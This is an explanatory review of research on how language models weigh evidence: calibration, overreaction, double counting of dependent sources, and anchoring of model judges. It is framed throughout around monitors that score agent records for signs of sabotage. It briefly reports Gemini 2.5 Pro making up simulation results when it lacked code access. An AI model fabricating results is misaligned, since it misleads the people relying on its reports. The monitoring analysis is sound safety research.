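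Reasoning largely removed these errors in the three models that supported it, all released in 2026. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. In a guessing game about animals, Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten answers.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the answer, so it requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, recognised this without a hint, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up simulation results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the exact answer. These results show that models can combine evidence well when they are told how to weigh it. They don't show whether an explicit calculation also helps when the model has to guess the likelihoods.

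Asking questions in separate conversations can also make a model's probabilities less consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* asked models for the probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions, such as giving a film a better chance of scoring at least 95% than of scoring at least 90%. When the questions came in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the cases for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 3 of the 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one. A monitor that scores different parts of a record in separate conversations may therefore produce probabilities that contradict each other.

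### Real findings from biology

The biology benchmark EDB-Bio tests how models update on evidence when they aren't given the likelihoods. Igoe and colleagues built it from published data on three kinds of hypothesis: that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, that a cancer cell line needs a particular gene to grow, and that a genetic variant influences a trait. The benchmark has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. An experiment that the model doesn't see determines whether each hypothesis counts as true.

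The model reads up to 16 other findings and gives a probability. For a hypothesis about a drug, the findings might include the effects of the same drug on other cells, the effects of a similar drug, and results that have nothing to do with the question. In the drug data, 88% of the findings are inconclusive and more than a third are deliberately unrelated. The model therefore has to find a modest amount of evidence among mostly uninformative findings, much as a monitor does.

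The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen3-30B. They also trained three versions of Qwen3-30B on the task, which they call Ibis0. Two of these state a probability in words, either directly or after reasoning. The third, a classifier, outputs a number without writing anything. In the table, the calibration gap is the average distance between a stated probability and how often hypotheses with that probability were true:

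| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 points |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 0.66 | 0.334 | 31 points |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.70 | 0.297 | 27 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 26 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 24 points |
| Ibis0, direct | 0.77 | 0.193 | 3 points |
| Ibis0, thinking | 0.73 | 0.207 | 3 points |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 7 points |

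When given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about three times in four. But its Brier score and GPT-5.6 Sol's were both somewhat worse than the score from always answering 50%.

The main reason is that both models gave probabilities that were too low overall, partly because of how the researchers built the test. Only about 9% of the measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect, but the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half are true. A model that starts from the 9% rate, without adjusting for this selection, begins about 10 dB too low. That alone can lead to a poor Brier score. For example, always answering 20% on a balanced set gives 0.34.

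The wrong starting point is only part of the problem. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse. To find out whether the models misjudge the findings themselves, we need a measure that doesn't depend on their starting belief.

### Measuring overreaction

Igoe and colleagues showed the models 768 of the test hypotheses, first without any findings and then with one more finding each time. They sorted the models' updates into five groups by size. Among updates that started from similar beliefs, they compared the odds that the hypothesis was true in each group with the odds after an update close to zero.

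The slope, which should be 1, summarizes the comparison:

slope = actual change in the odds of being true / change in the model's odds, both in decibans

(The slope in the coherence study is the other way up, with the model's change on top. There a value below 1 meant underreaction, while here it means overreaction.)

All the models had slopes below 1. The untrained Qwen3-30B, answering directly, had a slope of 0.13, so when it multiplied its odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still overreacted. Only Ibis0, answering directly, had a slope (0.89) close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

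On average, every model updated in the right direction, raising its belief after supporting findings, lowering it after opposing ones and changing it little after inconclusive ones. The models were worse at judging relevance. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to specific measurements of the gene in question, although biologists had ranked the measurements as more relevant. In the genetic data, all the models gave more weight to other effects of the same variant than the biologists' ranking justified. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking could be wrong in such cases.

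### Large steps, small total

Although the individual updates were too large, their combined effect was small. After all 16 findings, Claude Opus 5 had moved only 1.4 dB towards the truth on average, less than the amount that two of the fifty signs of sabotage should provide. When answering directly, the untrained Qwen3-30B moved furthest, by 4.4 dB, and had the worst Brier score.

If a model tripled every weight, its total would triple too. Large updates can produce a small total only if they mostly cancel. Suppose a model starts at 50% and reads 16 irrelevant findings. Eight happen to look supportive and raise its belief by 3 dB each, and the other eight happen to look unfavourable and lower it by 3 dB each. The model's belief moves by 48 dB, counting both directions, and ends at 50%, which is correct. Every update was still too large, because irrelevant findings should not have changed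 its belief at all.

The reported total is an average over many hypotheses, so moves can also cancel across hypotheses. Moves towards the truth count as positive and moves away from it as negative. A model could end many decibans from its starting point on every hypothesis and still average near zero if it often moved the wrong way.

So a small total doesn't show that a model used too little of the evidence, since the findings may not contain much. But the findings were informative for the hypotheses about genes that cancer cells need. The Ibis0 classifier started near 50% on these and raised the probability of the correct answer by 18 percentage points as it read the findings. The gains of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too small to distinguish from zero. Both still ranked these hypotheses well, with an AUROC of 0.80. They probably relied largely on what they already knew about the genes,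 so a good ranking doesn't show that a model used the evidence.

Whether the difference between steps and totals matters for a monitor depends on when it raises an alarm. Steps that cancel out do no harm if the monitor scores a record only at the end. But a few harmless items in a row can set off a monitor that raises an alarm whenever its running score crosses a threshold.

### Could random noise produce the same slope?

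It could produce at least part of it. Stated probabilities vary from one run to the next, and the researchers asked for each belief only once in this analysis. Some of the apparent updates are therefore random. Suppose that the starting belief is exact, and that each new answer equals the right one plus a random error. The expected slope is then:

slope = variance of the right updates / (variance of the right updates + variance of the errors)

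If the right updates and the errors are both typically about 1 dB, the slope is 0.5. If the errors are typically 2 dB, the slope is 0.2, even though the model neither overreacts nor underreacts on average. Errors of this size are plausible, because a model whose answer varies between 45% and 55% moves by 1.7 dB.

Rounding can have a similar effect, because the calculation leaves out updates of exactly zero. Suppose a model answers only in steps of five percentage points and reads ten findings that should each add half a point. It gives the same answer nine times and then jumps by five points. The total change is right, but the slope reflects only the jump, which is ten times the update that the last finding justifies.

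Igoe and colleagues say that sampling noise exaggerates the measured overreaction of models that write their answers. Two of their results suggest that noise is not the only cause. The Ibis0 classifier always gives the same number for the same text and hardly rounds, yet its slope was only 0.41. When Ibis0 answered directly, its slope was close to 1, even though the researchers sampled its answers at random and it repeated its previous probability in 68% of updates. It is still unknown how much of the overreaction in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is due to noise, but researchers could find out by asking for each belief several times and averaging the answers.

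The classifier's result also shows that a model can be erratic without being random. It may react strongly to a detail irrelevant to the hypothesis every time, so asking it again would not help.

### Order and opposite pairs

Igoe and colleagues also tested for effects of order and for errors in adding opposite findings. The first column shows how much higher the model's belief was when a convincing finding came first among neutral ones than when it came later, and the second shows the average error in adding the effects of a supporting finding and its mirror image:

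| Model | Extra weight in first place | Error in adding the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 0.69 dB | 7.54 dB |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.20 dB | 2.87 dB |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 dB | 0.26 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 dB | 1.55 dB |
| Ibis0, direct | 0.18 dB | 0.94 dB |
| Ibis0, thinking | −0.27 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Ibis0, classifier | 1.01 dB | 4.16 dB |

The order effects are small compared with those of the model judges, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the effect could be due entirely to chance. The errors in adding vary much more. An error of 7.54 dB, which arose from only two findings, is nearly as much as ten of the fifty signs of sabotage combined.

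GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not been trained on this task, added the pairs most accurately. It also overreacted to single findings, so its errors seem to come more from judging how much a finding should count than from adding two such judgments. But a model that hardly reacts to either finding passes this test easily, and adding two conflicting items is much easier than adding fifty that mostly agree. In a longer list, the errors might cancel or accumulate.

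### Training on a proper scoring rule

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best score, on average, when they state the probability they actually believe. If something has a 70% chance of being true, answering 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while answering 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). Igoe and colleagues used 1 minus each forecast's Brier score as the reward when training the two Ibis0 models that answer in words.

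For the model that answered directly, training reduced the calibration gap from 31 points to 3 and raised the slope from 0.13 to 0.89. The error in adding a pair fell from 7.54 dB to 0.94 dB. The reward depended only on the forecast for a given set of findings, not on the change between forecasts, so the better updates were a by-product of learning to give better forecasts.

Training with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee good updates, however. The researchers trained the classifier with another such rule, and it made the best forecasts of all. But its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been, and it had the largest order effect. Someone who compared only the final forecasts would therefore choose the classifier, even though it updates worse.

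Reasoning gave Ibis0 no clear advantage after training. The reasoning version had a slightly worse Brier score and AUROC than the direct version. In ProteinWorld, by contrast, reasoning accounted for almost all of the difference in performance. The biology task requires little calculation, and much of the skill seems to be recognising how much weight a finding deserves as evidence.

This skill did not carry over to new kinds of hypothesis. When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the three kinds and tested it on the third, it kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration improvement may have carried over mainly because half the hypotheses of every kind are true. A monitor trained this way on one kind of misconduct could learn to give sensible probabilities in general but still fail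 to detect the signs of another kind.

The researchers also tried using the improved beliefs to choose experiments. They calculated how much each possible experiment should reduce Ibis0's uncertainty and picked the best. The first experiment they picked this way provided 0.155 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. When they instead asked models to choose, no model's first choice provided more than 0.062 bits, and Ibis0 did no better than the others. They used the Ibis0 classifier to measure the information gained with every method, which may favour the method that also relied on it to choose.

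### Strength and amount

Two people may both think that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, one after seeing two flips and the other after forty. The strength of their evidence, meaning how far it points in one direction, is the same, but the second person has more of it. A run of heads should therefore change the first person's mind much faster.

The amount of earlier evidence matters when the task is to estimate a rate, such as the bias of a coin or how often an agent skips its tests. It doesn't matter separately if, for example, a die is either fair or loaded in one known way. The current odds then include all the information from earlier throws, so the next six adds 3 dB whether there have been two throws or two hundred.

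Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models take into account how much evidence they have already seen. They gave nine open models the results of up to 64 coin flips, either as a full record or as a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails", then added 16 new flips and measured how far the estimate moved. The formula for the coin gives the correct estimate, which rises from 50% to 45/82, or 54.9%, when 32 heads in 64 flips are followed by 12 heads in 16. A model that treats the 64 flips as only 9 ends at about 65%, and one that treats them as 151 ends at about 52%.

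By repeating this with different proportions of heads, the researchers calculated how many new flips the old belief was worth:

worth of the old belief = number of new flips × (influence of the old flips / influence of the new flips)

The influence of the old or new flips is how much the estimate changes when the proportion of heads in those flips changes. With 64 old flips and 16 new ones, the influences should be 64/82 and 16/82, a ratio of 4. Multiplying this ratio by the 16 new flips gives 64, which Li and colleagues call the weight of the belief. This is different from the weight of evidence, which is measured in decibans.

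Across the nine models, the 64 flips were worth between 20 and 53 when they came as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they came as a summary. The result also depended on the question. The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips or the probability of heads on the next one, which are the same thing for a good reasoner. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters:

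| Model | Next 100 flips: record | Next 100 flips: summary | Next flip: record | Next flip: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every number in the table should be 64. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest, which have 8 billion parameters. The layout of the text also mattered. When the 16 new flips were on the same line as the old record instead of a new line, they had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next flip.

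The form of the question may also explain why Gupta and colleagues found that flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. When Llama 3.1 8B continued a sequence of flips, its output depended on the earlier flips and not on a stated rate, but its answers to a question about the coin depended on the stated rate and not on the flips.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out each answer afresh from what they read in the text, without keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. The results with reasoning support this explanation. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips, in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

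Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 with both the full record and the summary. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons first, so its result doesn't show what it would do without reasoning. GPT-6 Sol treated a summary as worth only 55–73% as much as the full record, so the fault isn't limited to small or open models.

People make a related mistake. In a 1992 paper that Li and colleagues cite, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reported that people's confidence depends more on the strength of the evidence than on its amount.

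Systems that work through long records often replace the earlier parts with a summary to save space. If the summary keeps the conclusion but the model loses track of how much evidence supported it, the model will give the next few pages too much or too little weight. The direction of the error varies by model and question, so no single correction can remove it.

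## Do models weigh sources by their reliability and independence?

Ten reports of a burglary are strong evidence if ten people saw it, but little better than one report if one person saw it and told the other nine. Adding up the weight of all ten reports in the second case would double count what that one person saw.

Two of the strongest models tested in late 2026 combined dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated exactly how dependent the reports were. Models did much worse when they had to infer the dependence from clues. When asked directly, some could identify a shared source or the more reliable of two sources, but they made little use of this information when judging the evidence.

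### How much ten reports are worth

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is informative if each has studied different data, but if all three relied on the same credit-rating report, any mistake in that report affects all of them.

Each analyst's error then has a shared part and an individual part. Suppose that all the reports are equally accurate, and let ρ (rho) be the shared part's fraction of the error variance. This is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Averaging k reports divides the individual part by k but leaves the shared part as it was:

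error variance of the average = error variance of one report × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With n independent reports, the factor in brackets would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that k dependent ones are worth:

effective number of reports = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten reports are worth ten independent ones if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0. They are worth 5.3 if ρ is 0.1, 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many reports there are. The formula is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair is equally correlated. The correlation must be measured between errors rather than between reports, because independent witnesses also tend to agree when they are all right.

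The fifty signs of sabotage could easily be dependent. A broken test server, for example, might lead an honest agent to skip tests, open unusual files and write a vague summary. Applied to the fifty signs, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of signs | Total weight | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 39.6 dB | about 48% |
| 0.01 | 33.6 | 26.6 dB | about 4% |
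| 0.05 | 14.5 | 11.5 dB | about 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 3.7 dB | about 0.02% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the combined likelihood ratio falls from about 9,100 to about 2.3. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by reading a few records, reduces the probability from 48% to 4%. These figures are rough because they treat each sign as a measurement with normal error, when a sign is either present or absent, and because signs may be more strongly correlated in honest records than in sabotaged ones.

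Bara tested the effect on reports from a small language model, which read invented memos about a company and estimated its revenue from three figures in each memo. A formula then pooled the estimates and gave a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. When the formula treated all estimates as independent, the range contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With a formula that allowed for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%. The two formulas did equally well with 16 estimates from 16 different memos.

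The second formula still fell somewhat short of 95% because the model tended to misread the same memo the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. Asking one model the same question many times therefore provides much less new information than the same number of independent answers would.

### When the prompt states the dependence

Bara's experiment used formulas for the pooling, whereas Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had language models do it in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Every case in their task has an exact answer. An unknown value is either 0 or 1, and the prompt gives the starting probability that it is 1 (25%, 50% or 75%). Two independent sources each provide three reports. Each source has its own reading of the value, which may be wrong, and each report may misstate that reading.

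The researchers varied only the correlation between reports from the same source. They used four levels, from 0, where the reports err independently, to 1, where later reports necessarily repeat the first. In every condition, a single report is right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.86, or 2.7 dB. The prompt included the correlation and all the other probabilities.

The table shows how much the reports are worth when all three from one source agree, in units of one independent report. The last row shows how much weight Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model running without its thinking mode, gave them:

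| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second report adds | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0 |
| Third report adds | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.031 | 0 |
| All three together | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |

The reason for the fall is that a source's reports can at best reveal its reading. At a correlation of 0.3, the reading is right 74.9% of the time, so even someone who knew it for certain would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3, worth 1.77 independent reports. Three agreeing reports already provide 1.70. (The formula for normal errors gives 1.875 here, about 10% too much.)

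Shao and colleagues tested four commercial models on 2,976 cases. With both models reasoning at a low setting and given no advice about double counting, Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in 2,974 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. When the researchers replaced one report with a copy or rewording of an earlier one and labeled it as such, both models treated it as adding no evidence.

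The two weaker models made opposite mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level and counted three fully dependent reports almost as three independent ones. GPT-6 Luna, running without reasoning, repeated the starting probability in more than half of its answers, ignoring all six reports.

Writing out the calculation probably explains part of the difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 could still write some working before its answer. In a later run, a prompt to give only the answer cut its average output from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The two stronger models reasoned first, and their success also fits the earlier results with invented proteins.

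Real evidence doesn't come with a stated correlation. A follow-up kept the starting probability and the 65% reliability but described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Claude Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Most of the misses are not mistakes, because the exact answer used numbers that the models weren't given. For example, at a correlation of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 gave an agreeing source a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70, which is a reasonable guess from a verbal description.

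### Counting each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in every case, which made them less accurate whenever the reports were not fully dependent.

The loss was largest when the reports were independent, because following the instruction then meant discarding four useful reports out of six. Suppose the starting probability is 50% and all six reports are 1. Six independent reports give odds of 1.86⁶, or about 41 to 1, which is 98%. Using one report per source gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 78%. On average, the instruction raised the squared distance between each model's answer and the exact probability from almost zero to 0.044. The models' expected Brier score rose from 0.133 to 0.177,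 about what a perfect reasoner would get if the extra reports had been repetitions.

The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the correlation was 0.6 or 1, by correcting its overcounting, but hurt it when the correlation was 0 or 0.3. GPT-6 Luna improved when the reports were independent, but not by following the rule. It gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. Its average probably improved because the longer prompt made it repeat the starting probability less often.

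Shao and colleagues also calculated how well three simple rules would do if a model followed them perfectly. The numbers are average squared distances from the exact probability:

| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority as one report | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

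Taking the majority is better than taking the earliest report whenever a source can contradict itself. If two of its reports are 1 and one is 0, the exact weight is one report in favour of 1, but the earliest report is the 0 a third of the time. None of the three rules is best at every level. A milder note, which warned the models against both overcounting and undercounting and gave no rule, did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 much less than the strict rule did when the reports were fully dependent.

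Warnings about shared sources can also weaken independent evidence. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studied models that combine reports from several AI agents. The correct answers came from simulated sensors that err independently, so a copied report should add nothing. Some of the repeated material was summaries written by models. The researchers added statements about the sources to some prompts and a rule for combining the reports to others. According to Shao and colleagues, the statements could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or roughly 0.2 to 0.5 dB. A strong document would lose very little of its weight, but a sign worth 0.79 dB could lose more than half if the reduction were the same size.

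### When the model has to notice the dependence

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the reports alone whether they are independent. Bara proves this with two reports that agree on a claim that starts at even odds, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one report is a copy of the other, the claim is 70% likely to be true. If they are independent, it is 84.5% likely. The reports may read the same in both cases, so any single answer is off by at least seven percentage points in one case.

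Similar wording is an unreliable sign that reports share a source. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their text. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of original sources changed it by 0.04. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found the same weakness in news. Its program linked about 19% of 200,000 articles to a near-copy in another outlet. It recognised 92% of articles that the researchers had edited lightly, as newspapers do with agency stories, but none of the 200 that a language model had rewritten.

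Metales and colleagues then asked four older models whether claims about invented people were true. The models had no other information about these people, so only the reports could make a claim believable. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted, in percent:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
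|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Llama 3.2 3B seems to have counted distinct outlets, because it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks much better. The copies raised its acceptance by an amount that could be chance, and the note reduced it to zero.

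But zero is too low, because three reprints of one story are worth about as much as the story itself, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after reading a single report. Part of this gap comes from forcing the model to answer true or false, which can turn a small change in belief into a different answer. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of claims with one report, 59% with three copies, and none when the note was added. So the copies had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro after all, and the note did little more than cancel it.

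Mentioning a source may also signal doubt. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared statements presented as fact with the same statements attributed to a person. The attribution reduced the models' changes of belief by only about 5% to 25%, but it made their beliefs move in the opposite direction more often. The models may have learned that people often say "someone told me" when they have doubts.

Medical research provides a harder test, because two papers can report on the same patients without sharing any text. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of erenumab, a migraine drug that was found to work in a trial called STRIVE. The researchers paired STRIVE with either a later analysis of its data or the results of ARISE, a separate trial. Both support the claim that erenumab works. The later analysis can add detail about the STRIVE patients,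 but only ARISE provides independent confirmation.

When asked, GPT-5.5 distinguished the independent trial from the later analysis of the original trial in all ten attempts for each of three drug treatments. In separate conversations, it had to assess the evidence as a whole and mark whether the added paper was independent confirmation. It wrongly marked the later analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts per treatment. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats, which most models also discounted in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026).

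GPT-5.5 therefore had the papers and could tell that they shared a trial, but it didn't apply this knowledge when the question was about the drug. The evidence is limited because it covers only a few treatments, and a wrong mark doesn't show how overconfident the model would be in a stated probability.

GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake when it was given the trial identifiers and told to combine evidence from the same trial. In each of two further sets of trials, its errors fell from four out of five attempts to none, and it still gave the independent trial full weight. The much smaller Qwen3-4B made the mistake every time, even with the instruction.

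Such grouping helps only if it is correct. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) regrouped records without changing their content. Wrongly splitting a group added 10 to 33 percentage points to its influence, and wrongly merging groups removed 9 to 32 points. A monitor with a faulty list of which log entries share a cause could therefore do worse than one with no list.

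### Recognising a reliable source and using it

A source's weight should depend on its reliability as well as its independence. A source that has usually been right should count for more than one that has been right half the time. As with independence, a model may be able to identify the better source without giving it more weight.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether 13 models weigh sources by their reliability, using 500 invented scenarios. In each scenario, two observers contradict each other, for example about where something is or who has it. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The model has to choose which claim has more support. The researchers then swap the two track records, changing nothing else, and measure how far the choices shift towards the observer who now has the better record. In separate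 conversations, they ask the model which observer has been more reliable.

If we take the track records at face value, a source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, or 8.5 dB, and one that is right half the time provides no evidence. A model that uses the track records should therefore switch sides every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as wrong, because the less reliable observer may be right in a given case.

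They also measured how the choices changed when reports came from separate original records instead of one shared record. The results for six of the models, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, were:

| Model | Recognised the more reliable source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
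| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

All six models almost always identified the more reliable source, but the effect of reliability on their choices ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. Failure to identify the better source can't explain this. In scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B identified it both times, the effect was still under one point. Changing the order of the reports in the text shifted the same model's choices by 44 points.

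In the table, GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports were independent and hardly at all to who had been right before, while GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, did the reverse. But GPT-6 Sol did respond to independence in another comparison, where two speakers relayed either the same original record or two separate ones. This difference changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. The test behind the table also varied the sources' track records, which may already have determined most of GPT-6 Sol's choices.

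Percentage points of this kind don't measure how much weight a model gives to evidence, because a model that thinks a claim is 51% likely makes the same choice as one that thinks it is 99% likely. GPT-6 Sol's 100 points therefore show that it chose by track record when the other evidence was balanced, but not that it gave track records the right weight. It might still give a reliable source too much or too little weight when other evidence contradicts it. Shao and colleagues could detect such errors because their task had an exact answer, but they stated every reliability in advance.

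Ranking sources is also easier than estimating how reliable each one is. Qwen3.5-27B ranked the two unequal track records correctly 99% of the time but gave both exact scores correctly only 55% of the time. When the two observers had equally good or equally bad records, it never identified them as equal. A model that only ranks its sources can't calculate how many weak reports would outweigh one strong one.

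Zhang and colleagues then tried to increase the influence of track records in three Qwen models. Repeating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping them from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Putting the same facts in a structured list made no reliable further difference. When the list also included a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect rose to about 65 points in both models.

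The rule also reduced the influence of the reported events' timing by about 12 points in Qwen3.5-27B. In Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, the rule raised the effect of independence on the model's choices from 36 to 58 points, while the effect of track records stayed below one point under every prompt.

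## Do model judges follow one striking cue over the rest of the evidence?

Some models barely use a source's track record, but many give too much weight to a conspicuous remark. A model judge can give an earlier score or an expert's opinion more weight than all the evidence in the material it is judging.

A salient cue is one that changes a model judge's verdict more than its information warrants. To test for one, experimenters add, remove or reverse a cue while keeping the rest of the evidence fixed, then compare the verdicts. The difference shows the size of the cue's effect, but whether that effect is too large depends on how informative the cue is, which is harder to establish. For example, a random score carries no information, but a judge may have good reason to give it weight if nothing in the prompt shows that it is random.

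In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a single false cue overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Some of this deference is reasonable, but some is stronger than any plausible level of trust in the cue would justify.

### An earlier score

Some systems use a model judge to decide whether an answer is good enough. An answer that fails is revised and judged again, and its old score may still be in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score pulls the new one toward it even when the old score carries no information.

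They had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer for each of 20 tasks in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each model scored every answer many times, sometimes with no extra information and sometimes with a note that the answer was a revision, the number of the attempt, and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4. The table shows the effect of the note:

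| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Chance could explain Llama 3.1 8B's change in score and the last two models' changes in pass rate. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

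On one creative writing task, the researchers also looked at the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to the first digit of its score. Without the note, the digit was 5 with a probability of 93%. With the note, it was almost always 4, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If GPT-4.1 were using the earlier score as evidence, we would expect a 1.0 to lower its own score more than a 3.9.

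GPT-4.1 did respond to the number when it judged a summary, and each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. Telling it to disregard the note removed this dependence but not the overall drop, which was 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points. Apart from the number, the word "revision" may also lower a judge's expectations. In the creative writing task, mentioning only the revision lowered the average score from 5.00 to 4.80, while the full note lowered it to 4.36.

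Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. An older classifier had labelled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the classifier's errors when it judged the cases without seeing the label, but only 11% when the note included the wrong label. When the researchers added a made-up wrong label to the cases the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy on those cases fell from 76% to 68%.

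These figures measure only the harm done by labels, because the researchers never showed GPT-4.1 a correct one. Without any label, GPT-4.1 was right in about 49% of all 441 cases, no better than the old classifier. It is reasonable for a judge to give some weight to a label from a system that is at least as accurate as the judge.

### A confident note to a judge that can check

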